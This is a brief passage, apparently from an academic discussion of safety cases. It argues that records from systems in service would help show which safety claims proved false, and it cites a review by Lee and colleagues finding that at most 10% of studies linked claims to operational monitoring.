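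Records from systems in service would be more useful, particularly if they showed which claims turned out to be false. Few published safety cases are set up to produce them. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to operational monitoring and to decisions about what to do with the results.
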